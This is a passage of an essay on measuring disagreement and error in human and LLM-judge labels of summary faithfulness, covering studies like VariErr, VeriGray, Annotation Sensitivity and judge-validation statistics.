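| Neither | The premise gives only the lowest price | Accepted it | All accepted it |
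| Neither | The premise gives no maximum | Accepted it | All accepted it |
| False | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected it | Two accepted it |

Under the definition, "false" is an error here because the rater who gave it withdrew it. But two other raters found the explanation reasonable, and if one of them had written it, the same label would presumably have counted as a legitimate difference. A bad label also counts as legitimate if its rater refuses to withdraw it. The method therefore identifies labels that raters are willing to take back, which is useful but imperfect evidence of error.

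Raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explained labels (89%), yet 188 of the 500 items contained at least one label that counted as an error. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. So the data contained many mistakes, but much of the disagreement remained after they were removed. Alpha reached 0.69 when the team kept only the explanations that most of the other raters accepted. That increase provides little evidence about ambiguity, because deleting unpopular labels will usually raise agreement among the rest.

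Raters also have habits that don't depend on any particular sentence. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied the same four people and found that one of them chose "neither" most often and "true" least often. Given one label and its explanation, a program could identify the rater 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same rater, it succeeded 96.4% of the time. The program may have recognised people's writing style more than how they interpreted sentences. Still, the differences in how often they used each label suggest that some raters demand more support than others, and two such raters could label the drug sentence differently even if they read it the same way.

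Giving raters more information does not always reduce disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 inference items whose premises were photo captions. Five raters judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photo itself, giving a reason and a confidence score each time. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, with no clear change on average. A photo can clarify what a caption left open, but it also shows things that people interpret differently.

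The disagreement changed in amount or composition on 170 of the 225 items, by Riedler and colleagues' definition. Some of that may be ordinary inconsistency, since one different answer can change the result for a group of five and nobody judged the same caption twice. Raters' average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 on captions that split them three to two, not far below the 5.39 for unanimous ones. Asking raters how sure they are will therefore miss many sentences with two readings, because each rater may be sure of a different one.

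The team also compared 850 pairs of explanations for the 170 items, with both explanations in each pair written by the same rater. In 157 pairs, the rater kept the label but changed the reason. An evaluator who collects reasons only when labels differ would miss these cases.

### Adding categories

One way to record a real difference is to give it its own label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* does this in VeriGray, a benchmark of 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The labels are defined by how each sentence compares with the source document alone and with the document plus outside knowledge.

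| Label | When it applies | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence and states everything in it | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence without stating all of it | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | The document implies the sentence only in combination with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated | The document neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, and outside knowledge doesn't supply the missing support | 12% |
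| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence or document lead to different labels | Under 1% |

Raters choose a label by following a decision tree. They first decide whether the sentence states a fact, since a line like "Would you like to learn more?" gets the label "No-Fact". If it does, they check whether the document supports it, and whether explicitly or implicitly. If the document isn't enough, they search the web for the missing knowledge, and they must cite a reliable page to use "Out-Dependent". A sentence that still lacks support is either contradicting or fabricated. Raters use "Ambiguous" only when they go through the tree once for each reading of a sentence and this leads to different labels.

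VeriGray illustrates this with a summary of an article about a chemical plant. According to the article, plans to build the plant in Xiamen provoked a backlash in 2007, which prompted the local government to move it elsewhere. The summary says that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". If "in 2007" refers to the protests, the sentence is explicitly supported. If it refers to the relocation, the sentence is fabricated, because the article gives no date for the move. The final label is "Ambiguous", with both results attached.

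"Out-Dependent" covers a different problem, where a summary's support depends on knowledge from outside the source. For example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will consider the summary fully supported, while someone who doesn't know that Masters winners receive a green jacket will not. Both may understand the summary, but they differ over what they may add to the source. The extra label lets the evaluator decide later whether such additions are acceptable.

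The 9% may overstate how often ordinary summaries need outside knowledge. VeriGray's documents come from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that FaithBench's articles were chosen because automated error detectors had often disagreed about their summaries.

The figure of under 1% for ambiguous sentences is probably too low, because raters can label only the ambiguities they notice. A rater who reads "after taking the drug" as "because of the drug" without thinking of another reading will go through the tree only once. A second rater reviewed every sentence, but that helps only if the two raters read the sentence differently. The definitions don't settle how to read the drug sentence either. They let raters use their knowledge of how people use language without counting it as outside knowledge, and that knowledge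 could justify reading "some" as either "not all" or just "at least one".

*FaithBench* (2024) had already tried extra categories. It divides hallucinations, its term for unsupported content, into "unwanted" and "benign". Benign content isn't in the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, so a reader finds it "acceptable or welcomed". Another category, "questionable", is for content that isn't clearly a hallucination and that people may classify differently.

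*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* criticises these definitions as subjective and hard to apply consistently, and the criticism seems fair. Raters have to guess what readers would welcome to use "benign", and how other raters would answer to use "questionable". The web page that VeriGray asks for is easier to check. In one example, a summary dates a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, but the article says only that it was the prize's 46th year. FaithBench's raters all marked the summary as consistent with the article. VeriGray marks it "Out-Dependent" because a reader has to look up which year that was.

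Another of VeriGray's corrections is less convincing. An article says that Turkey insists a Russian jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and that Russia says the jet was inside Syrian airspace. The summary says Turkey claims the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. FaithBench's raters unanimously called this unwanted, whereas VeriGray calls it ambiguous because "its" could refer to different countries. But hardly any reader would think that Turkey was complaining about Syria's airspace. VeriGray tells raters to keep every plausible reading without saying how plausible a reading must be, so raters may have to do some of the same guessing with "Ambiguous" as with "questionable".

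### Rewriting the sentence

Another remedy is to replace the sentence with a clearer one. Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* with model-written summaries of 32 amateur short stories. In one story, "strange figures" take someone away, and the summary says aliens did it. Some readers consider that a fair summary, while others point out that the story never mentions aliens.

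Subbiah and colleagues sorted such problems into four types. A summary may use vague or misleading wording that overlaps in meaning with the story's without matching it, assume a small detail, leave out part of a causal chain, or state outright what the author only implied. The first type was the most common. Summaries written by people were ambiguous too. All three raters gave the same label to 76% of sentences in summaries by graduate students and 73% of those in summaries by models, a difference that was not significant.

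The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the story, the summary and one sentence at a time, and asked it to change anything subjective with as few edits as possible. For each sentence the model rewrote, three raters saw a summary containing either the original or the new version, chosen at random, and judged whether the sentence was faithful to the story. They then saw the other version and chose the better one.

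| | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters gave the same label | 36% | 57% |
| At least two raters judged it faithful | 20% | 89% |
| Raters preferred it | 23% | 77% |

Agreement rose by 21 percentage points, from 36% of the original sentences to 57% of the rewritten ones. The rise was statistically significant, but the samples were probably small, because the exact percentages correspond to 16 of 44 original sentences and 27 of 47 rewritten ones.

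The difference in acceptance in the second row of the table could explain part of the difference in agreement in the first. Suppose raters had ignored the sentences and said "faithful" at random, 29% of the time for originals and 80% for rewrites. At least two of the three would have accepted about 20% of the originals and 90% of the rewrites, much as the real raters did. All three would have agreed on 38% of the originals and 52% of the rewrites. This doesn't mean that anyone guessed, but about 14 of the 21 points could come from rewrites being easier to accept, without any reduction in ambiguity.

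The team got better evidence that ambiguity causes disagreement by having a model add one of the four problems to clear sentences or remove it from ambiguous ones. All three raters agreed on 56% of the sentences meant to be clear and 27% of those meant to be ambiguous.

As with claims that a model has split and rewritten, agreement on the new sentences does not show what the originals claimed. Claude could also see the story, so it could replace a disputed claim with one that the story supports. If "aliens" becomes "strange figures", everyone can accept the sentence, but the claim about aliens is gone. The same method might turn "Some patients improved after taking the drug" into "All 40 patients on the drug improved, as did all 40 on the placebo." Raters would agree that the report supports this. A patient who had read the original sentence might still believe that the drug worked, and the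 labels would not show this.

A different design could use rewriting to study the original. The model would see the summary but not the source, and would write one version for each reasonable reading. Raters could then say which versions match how they read the original, before judging any of them against the source.

### Letting raters accept more than one answer

Evaluators can also leave the sentence unchanged and let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this selection a response set, in contrast to a forced choice of one answer. The paper is about how evaluators check automated judges, where a single "correct" label can penalise a judge for choosing another reasonable answer.

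Suppose that, of 100 raters labelling the drug sentence, 30 accept only "supported", 30 accept only "unsupported", and 40 think both are reasonable. If they have to choose one answer and three quarters of the 40 choose "supported", the share of "supported" labels is 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.60. A group in which 60 raters accept only "supported" and 40 accept only "unsupported" would produce the same share. With response sets, the groups look different, because 70 raters in the first group accept each answer, compared with 60 and 40 in the second.

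Guerdan and colleagues write the general relationship as

O = F(Eθ*)

θ* is the share of raters who would consistently accept each set of answers, E describes the mistakes raters make in reporting their set, F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each option when forced to choose one, and O is the distribution of labels the evaluator sees. The paper proves that even if raters make no mistakes, the evaluator can recover θ* from O only when the options include one for every possible set. A yes-or-no question would need a "maybe" option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

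People and automated judges may choose differently when both answers seem reasonable. A judge could recognize both readings of the drug sentence as often as the 100 raters do, but always choose "unsupported" when it has to pick one. It would then look wrong against the raters' majority label. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, differences of this kind often distorted the choice of judge more than raters' mistakes did. When the options covered every set of reasonable answers, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings with incomplete options.

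They then compared five models as judges of toxic comments. The dataset contained only forced choices and combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many people who gave that combined answer would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two of the models matched the raters' decisions about whether to remove a comment.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
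|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual method, which counts matches with the majority label, selects Claude in every row. Claude is the better choice up to 20%, but at 30% its score is about 34% lower than Mistral's, the same figure that Guerdan and colleagues give for the loss in performance from using the usual method. The best judge therefore depends on a number that nobody had measured. Mistral's scores also rise from 6% to 100% as expected for a judge that flags almost every comment, so its high scores don't show that it recognizes disagreement better.

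The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that forced-choice ratings can lead evaluators to select judges that perform up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This is stronger evidence that the problem is general than one toxicity dataset could provide, although the loss may differ in size for faithfulness labels.

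The VariErr data show a practical weakness of response sets. Four raters each labelled 500 items, which makes 2,000 occasions, and could give several labels each time. They produced 1,933 explained labels and 331 answers of "I don't know", so they gave more than one answer at most about 13% of the time. Yet the items averaged 1.76 different labels across the four raters. Most raters apparently saw only one of the possible answers, and other raters supplied the rest. An evaluator therefore still needs several raters per sentence, even if each rater may choose several labels.

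A response set also doesn't show why both answers are acceptable. A rater might tick "supported" and "unsupported" for the drug sentence because she sees two readings of "after", or because she has settled on one reading but isn't sure how much evidence counts as support.

### Matching the remedy to the purpose

Extra categories suit a benchmark that compares models on clear errors. In one of its two scoring methods, VeriGray excludes the "Out-Dependent" and "Ambiguous" sentences, so a detector's score doesn't depend on disputed cases. An evaluator should report how many sentences this removes, because a model that writes vaguely could otherwise avoid being marked down. The label for outside knowledge is also appropriate when the dispute is about the source, as with the green jackets, because rewriting the summary's grammar wouldn't resolve it.

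Rewriting an ambiguous sentence is best for someone about to publish the text. If a hospital can replace a sentence about a drug in its draft summary with one that patients won't misread, it doesn't need to know what the original claimed. Rewriting is unsuitable for measuring how often a model misleads people, because it changes the sentences being tested.

Response sets are most useful for checking an automated judge, where the aim is to avoid penalising reasonable answers. They are less useful for estimating what readers believe, because a patient who reads the drug sentence usually comes away with one belief, even if she would accept another answer on reflection. To measure those beliefs, an evaluator has to collect readers' own paraphrases.

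Asking raters to explain and then review their labels can help with any of these purposes, but it takes a lot of time. In VariErr, the two rounds took each rater about 41 hours for 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes per item for the four raters combined. Most evaluators would have time to do this only for the sentences their raters labelled differently, plus a random sample of the rest to find cases where raters chose the same label but read the sentence differently.

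## Testing whether the labels are stable

A rater who gives a good reason for labelling the drug sentence "supported" may still label it "unsupported" a month later, or after reading a different guideline. An evaluator needs a separate comparison to measure each kind of change.

| Who labels the outputs again | Instruction | What changed labels reflect |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater, weeks later | Same | Inconsistency within one person |
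| A different rater | Same | That inconsistency, plus lasting differences between people |
| A different group of raters | New | Both of these, plus the effect of the instruction |

Each row includes the variation in the rows above it, so a comparison of two instructions means little until the evaluator knows how much labels change when the instruction stays the same.

### Asking the same rater twice

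Researchers seldom check whether raters give the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 relevant ones that reported such a check. They then had crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four tasks, and do so again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds.

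| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

The third task is the closest to labelling faithfulness. Pairs of raters disagreed on 41.4% of its items, while individual raters contradicted their own earlier labels on 27.4%. About two thirds of the disagreement would therefore remain if the same person labelled the items twice. The other 14 percentage points reflect lasting differences between people, compared with only 4 to 6 points in the other tasks. Raters may have personal standards for what follows from a sentence, though 16 people and 50 items allow only a rough estimate. Labels on ordinary outputs should be steadier, because Abercrombie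 and colleagues chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed.

The VariErr raters stood by most of their own labels, but they were reviewing a written argument for each one. Abercrombie and colleagues' raters had to work out the answer again. Their test is more relevant to most evaluations, where each rater labels an output only once.

The interval between ratings matters, because a rater who sees an item again within the hour may remember the answer. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the interval grew. In one of them, it fell steadily from one week to two weeks to a month. The measure of consistency matters too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeat score was within one point of the original,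 but someone who picked at random from the three middle scores would land within one point 78% of the time. A one-point change can also reverse the label if only 4 and 5 count as "supported".

Raters can also change their judgments in similar ways, and agreement between them won't reveal the change. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. Both had changed how they ranked the texts, and in similar ways.

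Practice is one possible reason for such a change. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) looked for effects of practice by having raters label the same texts before and after the main task. An evaluator can do this with little extra work by putting the same few dozen outputs at the start and end of a project. If the labels differ, the later ones may be better, but the evaluator should know that the standard changed during the project.

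Some steps of a task may be more stable than others. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, even though the expert had invented the scheme. The study covers only one expert, and the functions had names but no definitions. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat each step separately when labelling claims, since a rater could read the drug sentence in two different ways and give it the same verdict both times.

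Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat labels would also explain why raters disagree. If raters disagree with one another but each gives the same label the second time, they probably hold different views. If their own labels change too, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be careless. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they recommend repeat labelling for much the same purpose.

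The evidence for this diagnosis is weak. Two experts sorted Abercrombie and colleagues' items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, but these categories did not predict how much raters agreed with themselves or each other (p = 0.26). The experts also agreed poorly on the categories (kappa 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task). The drug sentence suggests another problem, which is that a rater who always reads "after" as "because of" will give it the same label every time, even though it has more than one reading.

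### What agreement within one group leaves out

Raters may agree only because they all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues point out. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, provide a formula that shows why such agreement can't predict the labels under another instruction. Suppose group X and group Y label the same items under different conditions. Then, approximately,

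κₓ = ρ × √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

IRR_X and IRR_Y are the chance-corrected agreement within each group. κₓ, or cross-kappa, is the chance-corrected agreement between raters from different groups. ρ is the correlation between the average labels the two groups would give each item if random error were removed.

Agreement within the groups sets an upper limit on κₓ but can't determine ρ, however much data is collected. If that agreement is 0.9 in both groups, κₓ will be about 0.9 when the two instructions lead to the same labels and about 0 when they lead to unrelated ones.

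Wong and colleagues measure how similar two labelling exercises are by dividing cross-kappa (κₓ) by the square root of the product of the agreement within each exercise. This keeps careless raters from making the exercises look more different than they are. They demonstrated the method with four million judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They varied only the raters, but say that the method also suits a change of guidelines. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends the method for tasks that researchers repeat at intervals or in different settings, and treats a cross-kappa far below the agreement within groups as a sign that the results don't hold beyond the original setting.

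Two instructions can have a high ρ and still produce different shares of unsupported outputs. If a broad instruction makes every output ten percentage points more likely to be labeled "unsupported", the average labels under the two instructions still correlate perfectly, so an evaluator also has to compare the shares.

### Dividing the variation by source

Once an evaluator has repeat labels from several raters, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Chew and colleagues model the log-odds that a label is wrong, which is the logarithm of the probability of an error divided by the probability of a correct label:

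log-odds of an error = average + item + rater + moment

The terms after the average are adjustments for the three sources of error in their framework. The variance of each set of adjustments shows how much that source contributes to the error.

In the VariErr data, the main source of variance depended on what counted as an error. With the consensus label as the standard, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance that the model assigned to these sources, differences between raters 13%, and differences between the two rounds 7%. When a label counted as an error only if its own rater later rejected it, nearly all the variance was between raters. There were only four raters, so one who often rejected their own labels could have a large effect.

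In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a newly recruited rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The model would attribute much of this gap to the rater. But a single round of labels can't show whether the newcomer was always strict, had misunderstood the instruction or was having an unusual day. Having the newcomer label the items again on another day would help rule out the unusual day, and discussing the guideline with them might show which of the other two explanations is right.

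To cover the instruction as well, an evaluator could add two terms:

log-odds of "unsupported" = average + output + rater + instruction + (output × instruction) + moment

The instruction term measures shifts across all outputs, such as when a broad instruction makes raters stricter about everything. The output × instruction term measures shifts that affect only some outputs. For example, labels for the drug sentence should change when raters have to consider what a patient would infer, but labels for "Half of the patients took a placebo" should not. If the instruction term is large and the output × instruction term is small, the new wording has probably made raters stricter without changing how they read particular sentences.

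Estimating all these terms requires several raters for each output under each instruction, and some raters who label the same outputs twice. Randomly assigning each rater to one instruction works best, because someone who has just learned to look for implied causes may keep doing so under a different instruction. With only two instructions, an evaluator can estimate the difference between them but not how widely labels would vary across all reasonable wordings.

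The division also shows that a larger project would reduce only some of the uncertainty. More outputs reduce the uncertainty from sampling, and more raters reduce the influence of any one person, but neither reduces the uncertainty from having chosen one instruction out of many.

### Five versions of a task on the same tweets

The best evidence on the size of such effects comes from labels of offensive language and hate speech, not from labels of claims. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of a labelling task. Everyone read a tutorial with definitions and examples. The versions differed in the order of the questions and how they were split across screens. Three raters labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each version.

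| Version | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C. Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D. All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E. All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Across the versions, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for the share of offensive labels and 2.7 points for the share of hate labels. Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

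The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.8 points for the share of tweets labeled offensive in a sample of 3,000. If the five versions are typical of the designs a researcher might reasonably choose, the margin becomes about 6.7 points. A sample ten times larger would reduce the 1.8-point margin to about 0.6 points but hardly change the 6.7-point margin.

Some of the smaller differences are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that version C produced significantly fewer hate speech labels than version B (t = 5.93), but the gap is only 1.4 percentage points. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a t of about 2. Matching the labels by tweet could raise that figure, while accounting for consistently strict raters would normally lower it.

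They also compared the majority labels from each pair of versions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 for offence and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate. Some of this disagreement may be due to the change of raters, because three new raters could reach a different majority even on an identical task. No second group repeated any version, so this effect can't be measured directly. Versions B and C allow a rough estimate, since they differ only in the order of two questions, and their alpha for offence was 0.73. Version A's alpha with the other four was lower, at 0.63 to 0.66, so putting both questions on one screen probably changed some labels.

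These results may not carry over to claims. Kern and colleagues note that in surveys, questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts. Checking whether a trial report gives a certain number of patients is close to a factual question, so the labels should be fairly stable. Deciding whether "improved after taking the drug" suggests a cause is closer to an opinion, so those labels may depend more on how the task is presented. The experiment also kept the definitions the same, so it doesn't measure how much changing them would affect the labels.

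### Automated judges on the same tweets

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4, label the 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs that used the same definitions. In some designs the model judged offence and hate separately, and in others it judged them together, in either order. The designs also varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

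The models mostly repeated their labels when nothing changed, with a median kappa of 0.91 between runs. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. The real drop may be larger, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common label from three runs, which varies less than the label from a single run. Median agreement with the human majority was 0.54.

The next table shows how the 95% margin of error for the share of labels, in percentage points, grows as Reiter and colleagues add each source of variation.

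| Sources included | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| + repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| + task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| + choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

A researcher who ran one model three times under one design would see the variation in the second row and might conclude that the result was precise. Asking the models how sure they were would not solve this problem. Their stated confidence matched how often they agreed with their own other labels much better than how often they agreed with people, and asking for it raised the share of "offensive" labels by 2.3 percentage points.

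To compare the models with Kern and colleagues' raters, the team left out the designs that asked for confidence, which left six. The standard deviation across those six was 4.6 points for offence and 5.1 for hate, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures. But three of the designs showed the models six tweets at once, which no human version did, and showing tweets in batches had the largest average effect on the models' offence labels. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that models are more sensitive than people to the same changes.

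The same kind of change could affect people and models in opposite ways. Asking about offence and hate together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7. Evaluators who have tested an instruction on people therefore still need to test it on the automated judge. Reiter and colleagues also kept the wording constant, so their margins don't include anything a rewritten prompt would add.

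### A test of two instructions

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how much a broad instruction changes faithfulness labels. She randomly divides her raters into two groups and gives both the same 400 outputs. She tells one group to judge only what the words mean and the other to judge everything a reader would take from them. Each output gets one label from each group.

| | Broad: supported | Broad: unsupported | Total |
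|---|---|---|---|
| Literal: supported | 312 | 40 | 352 |
| Literal: unsupported | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The share of unsupported outputs rises from 12% to 20%, a difference of 8 points. Because both groups labelled the same outputs, the uncertainty depends on the outputs that switched, 40 in one direction and 8 in the other. The standard error is

√[40 + 8 − (40 − 8)² / 400] / 400 = √45.44 / 400

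or about 1.7 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 11.3 points. If each group had labelled a different set of 400 outputs with the same results, the interval would have been about 3 to 13.

This calculation treats the 400 pairs of labels as independent, which they aren't if each rater labels many outputs. If each group has ten raters who label 40 outputs each, and raters' personal rates of choosing "unsupported" vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval widens to about 2.5 to 13.5. Adding raters would then narrow the interval more than adding outputs would.

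The evaluator can't attribute all 48 label changes, which affect 12% of the outputs, to the instruction. To see how many labels change when the instruction stays the same, she gives a third group the literal instruction again. This group's labels differ from the first literal group's on 24 outputs. She should therefore expect half of the 48 changes just from using different people on a different day.

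The control's effect on the 8-point difference depends on the direction of the 24 switches. If 12 go each way, both literal groups label 48 outputs "unsupported" and the estimate remains 8 points. The control then changes only how many individual switches are attributed to the broad instruction. Under that instruction, 40 outputs switched to "unsupported", 28 more than in the control, and 8 switched to "supported", 4 fewer than in the control. Together, these differences account for the net change of 32 outputs. The evaluator can't tell which of the 40 outputs make up the 28 without collecting more labels for each.

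If 18 of the 24 outputs switch to "unsupported" and 6 switch from it, the repeat group labels 60 outputs "unsupported", a rise of 3 points with no new instruction. Compared with this group, the broad instruction adds 5 points instead of 8. If 48 outputs again differ between the repeat group and the broad group, the 95% interval is about 1.6 to 8.4 points. The two literal groups might differ because one happened to include stricter raters, so it would be sensible to pool them rather than choose the one that gives the more convenient answer.

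The same data can be used to calculate Wong and colleagues' measure of similarity. With 12 switches each way, kappa is 0.72 between the two literal groups and 0.56 between the literal and broad groups. If a fourth group repeated the broad instruction and reached a kappa of 0.75 with the first broad group, the similarity would be 0.56 / √(0.72 × 0.75), or about 0.76. A value near 1 would mean that the drop in agreement came from ordinary inconsistency, but 0.76 suggests that the two instructions lead raters to pick out partly different outputs.

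### Controls in advertising surveys

People who study misleading advertisements also need to find out what a text conveys beyond its literal words. In American false-advertising disputes, expert witnesses often show one group of consumers the advertisement and a control group a version without the disputed element. Both groups answer the same questions about what the advertisement says or suggests. The expert then subtracts the percentage of the control group that reports the disputed message from the percentage of the other group that does.

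Suppose an advertisement for vitamin tablets shows a family playing in the snow while their neighbours sneeze, and 45% of viewers say it claims that the tablets prevent colds. If 20% say the same about a version without the sneezing neighbours, only 25 percentage points are due to the neighbours. The other 20 may come from people who already believe that vitamins prevent colds, who guess, or who pick up a hint from the question.

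A broad instruction that warns raters about implied causes might lead them to find such claims everywhere. Repeating the instruction with another group wouldn't reveal that, because the new raters would read the same warning. The evaluator could instead keep the instruction and give some raters a control summary: "All 40 patients on the drug improved, as did all 40 on the placebo." If 60% say that the original summary claims the drug works and 15% say so about the control, the original wording accounts for 45 points. If 50% say so about the control, most of the "yes" labels on the original come from the instruction or from what raters already believe about drugs. Evaluators could use this control along with the test of two instructions, which changes the question and keeps the text the same.

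The control text has to leave out the disputed suggestion without introducing another. "Some patients improved during the drug trial" would be a poor control because many readers would still credit the drug, so the subtraction would understate what the original sentence conveys.

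## Using the labels as ground truth

When an evaluator treats the labels as the correct answers, any errors in them carry over into the scores. Suppose raters label one claim in ten wrongly, whichever model wrote it. If 5% of a model's claims are really unsupported, raters will label 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14% of them "unsupported". If another model has twice as many unsupported claims, raters will label 18% of its claims "unsupported". The better model still ranks first, but the other model appears to have only about 1.3 times as many unsupported claims.

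The ranking of two models can change if rater errors depend on how each model writes. Suppose the instruction calls for a literal reading, and 5% of model A's claims and 8% of model B's are unsupported on that reading. Raters catch all of these. But model A often writes "improved after taking the drug", and some raters take this to mean that the drug caused the improvement. As a result, they wrongly reject 10% of A's supported claims, compared with 2% of B's. The measured rates are then 14.5% for A and 9.8% for B, and labelling more outputs would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

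### How a less accurate judge can score higher

Researchers often check an automated judge by counting how often it matches the raters. Let *a* be the share of outputs the judge labels correctly and *e* the share the raters label wrongly. If there are two possible labels and the judge's mistakes are independent of the raters', the labels match when both are right or both are wrong:

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

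With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, this comes to 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A judge that copies every label, including the raters' errors, is right only 90% of the time but scores 1.00.

A judge can outscore a more accurate one by copying only some of the raters' errors. The table shows the expected number of matches with the raters' labels on 100 outputs, ten of which the raters labelled wrongly.

| Judge's mistakes | Mistakes shared with the raters | Labels matched |
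|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.5 (chance) | 86 |
| 10 | 1 (chance) | 82 |
| 10 | 4 | 88 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

Even a perfect judge matches only 90 labels here. A judge that matches more must share over half of its mistakes with the raters.

Whether a label counts as a mistake depends on the reading the instruction calls for, so nobody can estimate *e* before choosing a reading. If the instruction calls for a literal reading, a rater who takes "after" to mean "because of" is mistaken, but a judge that makes the same mistake is scored as correct because it matches her label.

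*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with grammar labels. Language models checked a benchmark of English sentence pairs and agreed with a majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But the best model was only about as good as one person at finding the pairs with doubtful labels. Most of the benchmark's labels were right, so a model could score well by rarely disagreeing with them.

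Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe a judge by two rates instead of one: *s*, the share of correct outputs it accepts, and α, the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. If θ is the true share of correct outputs, the judge accepts a share q = sθ + α(1 − θ), and therefore

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims, 30% of unsupported claims and 83% of all claims. The corrected share of supported claims is (0.83 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 82%.

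An evaluator needs human labels to estimate *s* and α, sometimes more than using the judge saves. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with another model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with fixed answers. Even under idealised assumptions, only six pairings would have needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample of the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken about four times as many labels as checking a random sample.

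The formula is also limited because claims have no fixed answers. If *s* and α come from raters' labels, the formula estimates the share of claims that those raters would have accepted. It corrects for the judge's differences from the raters but not for the raters' own errors.

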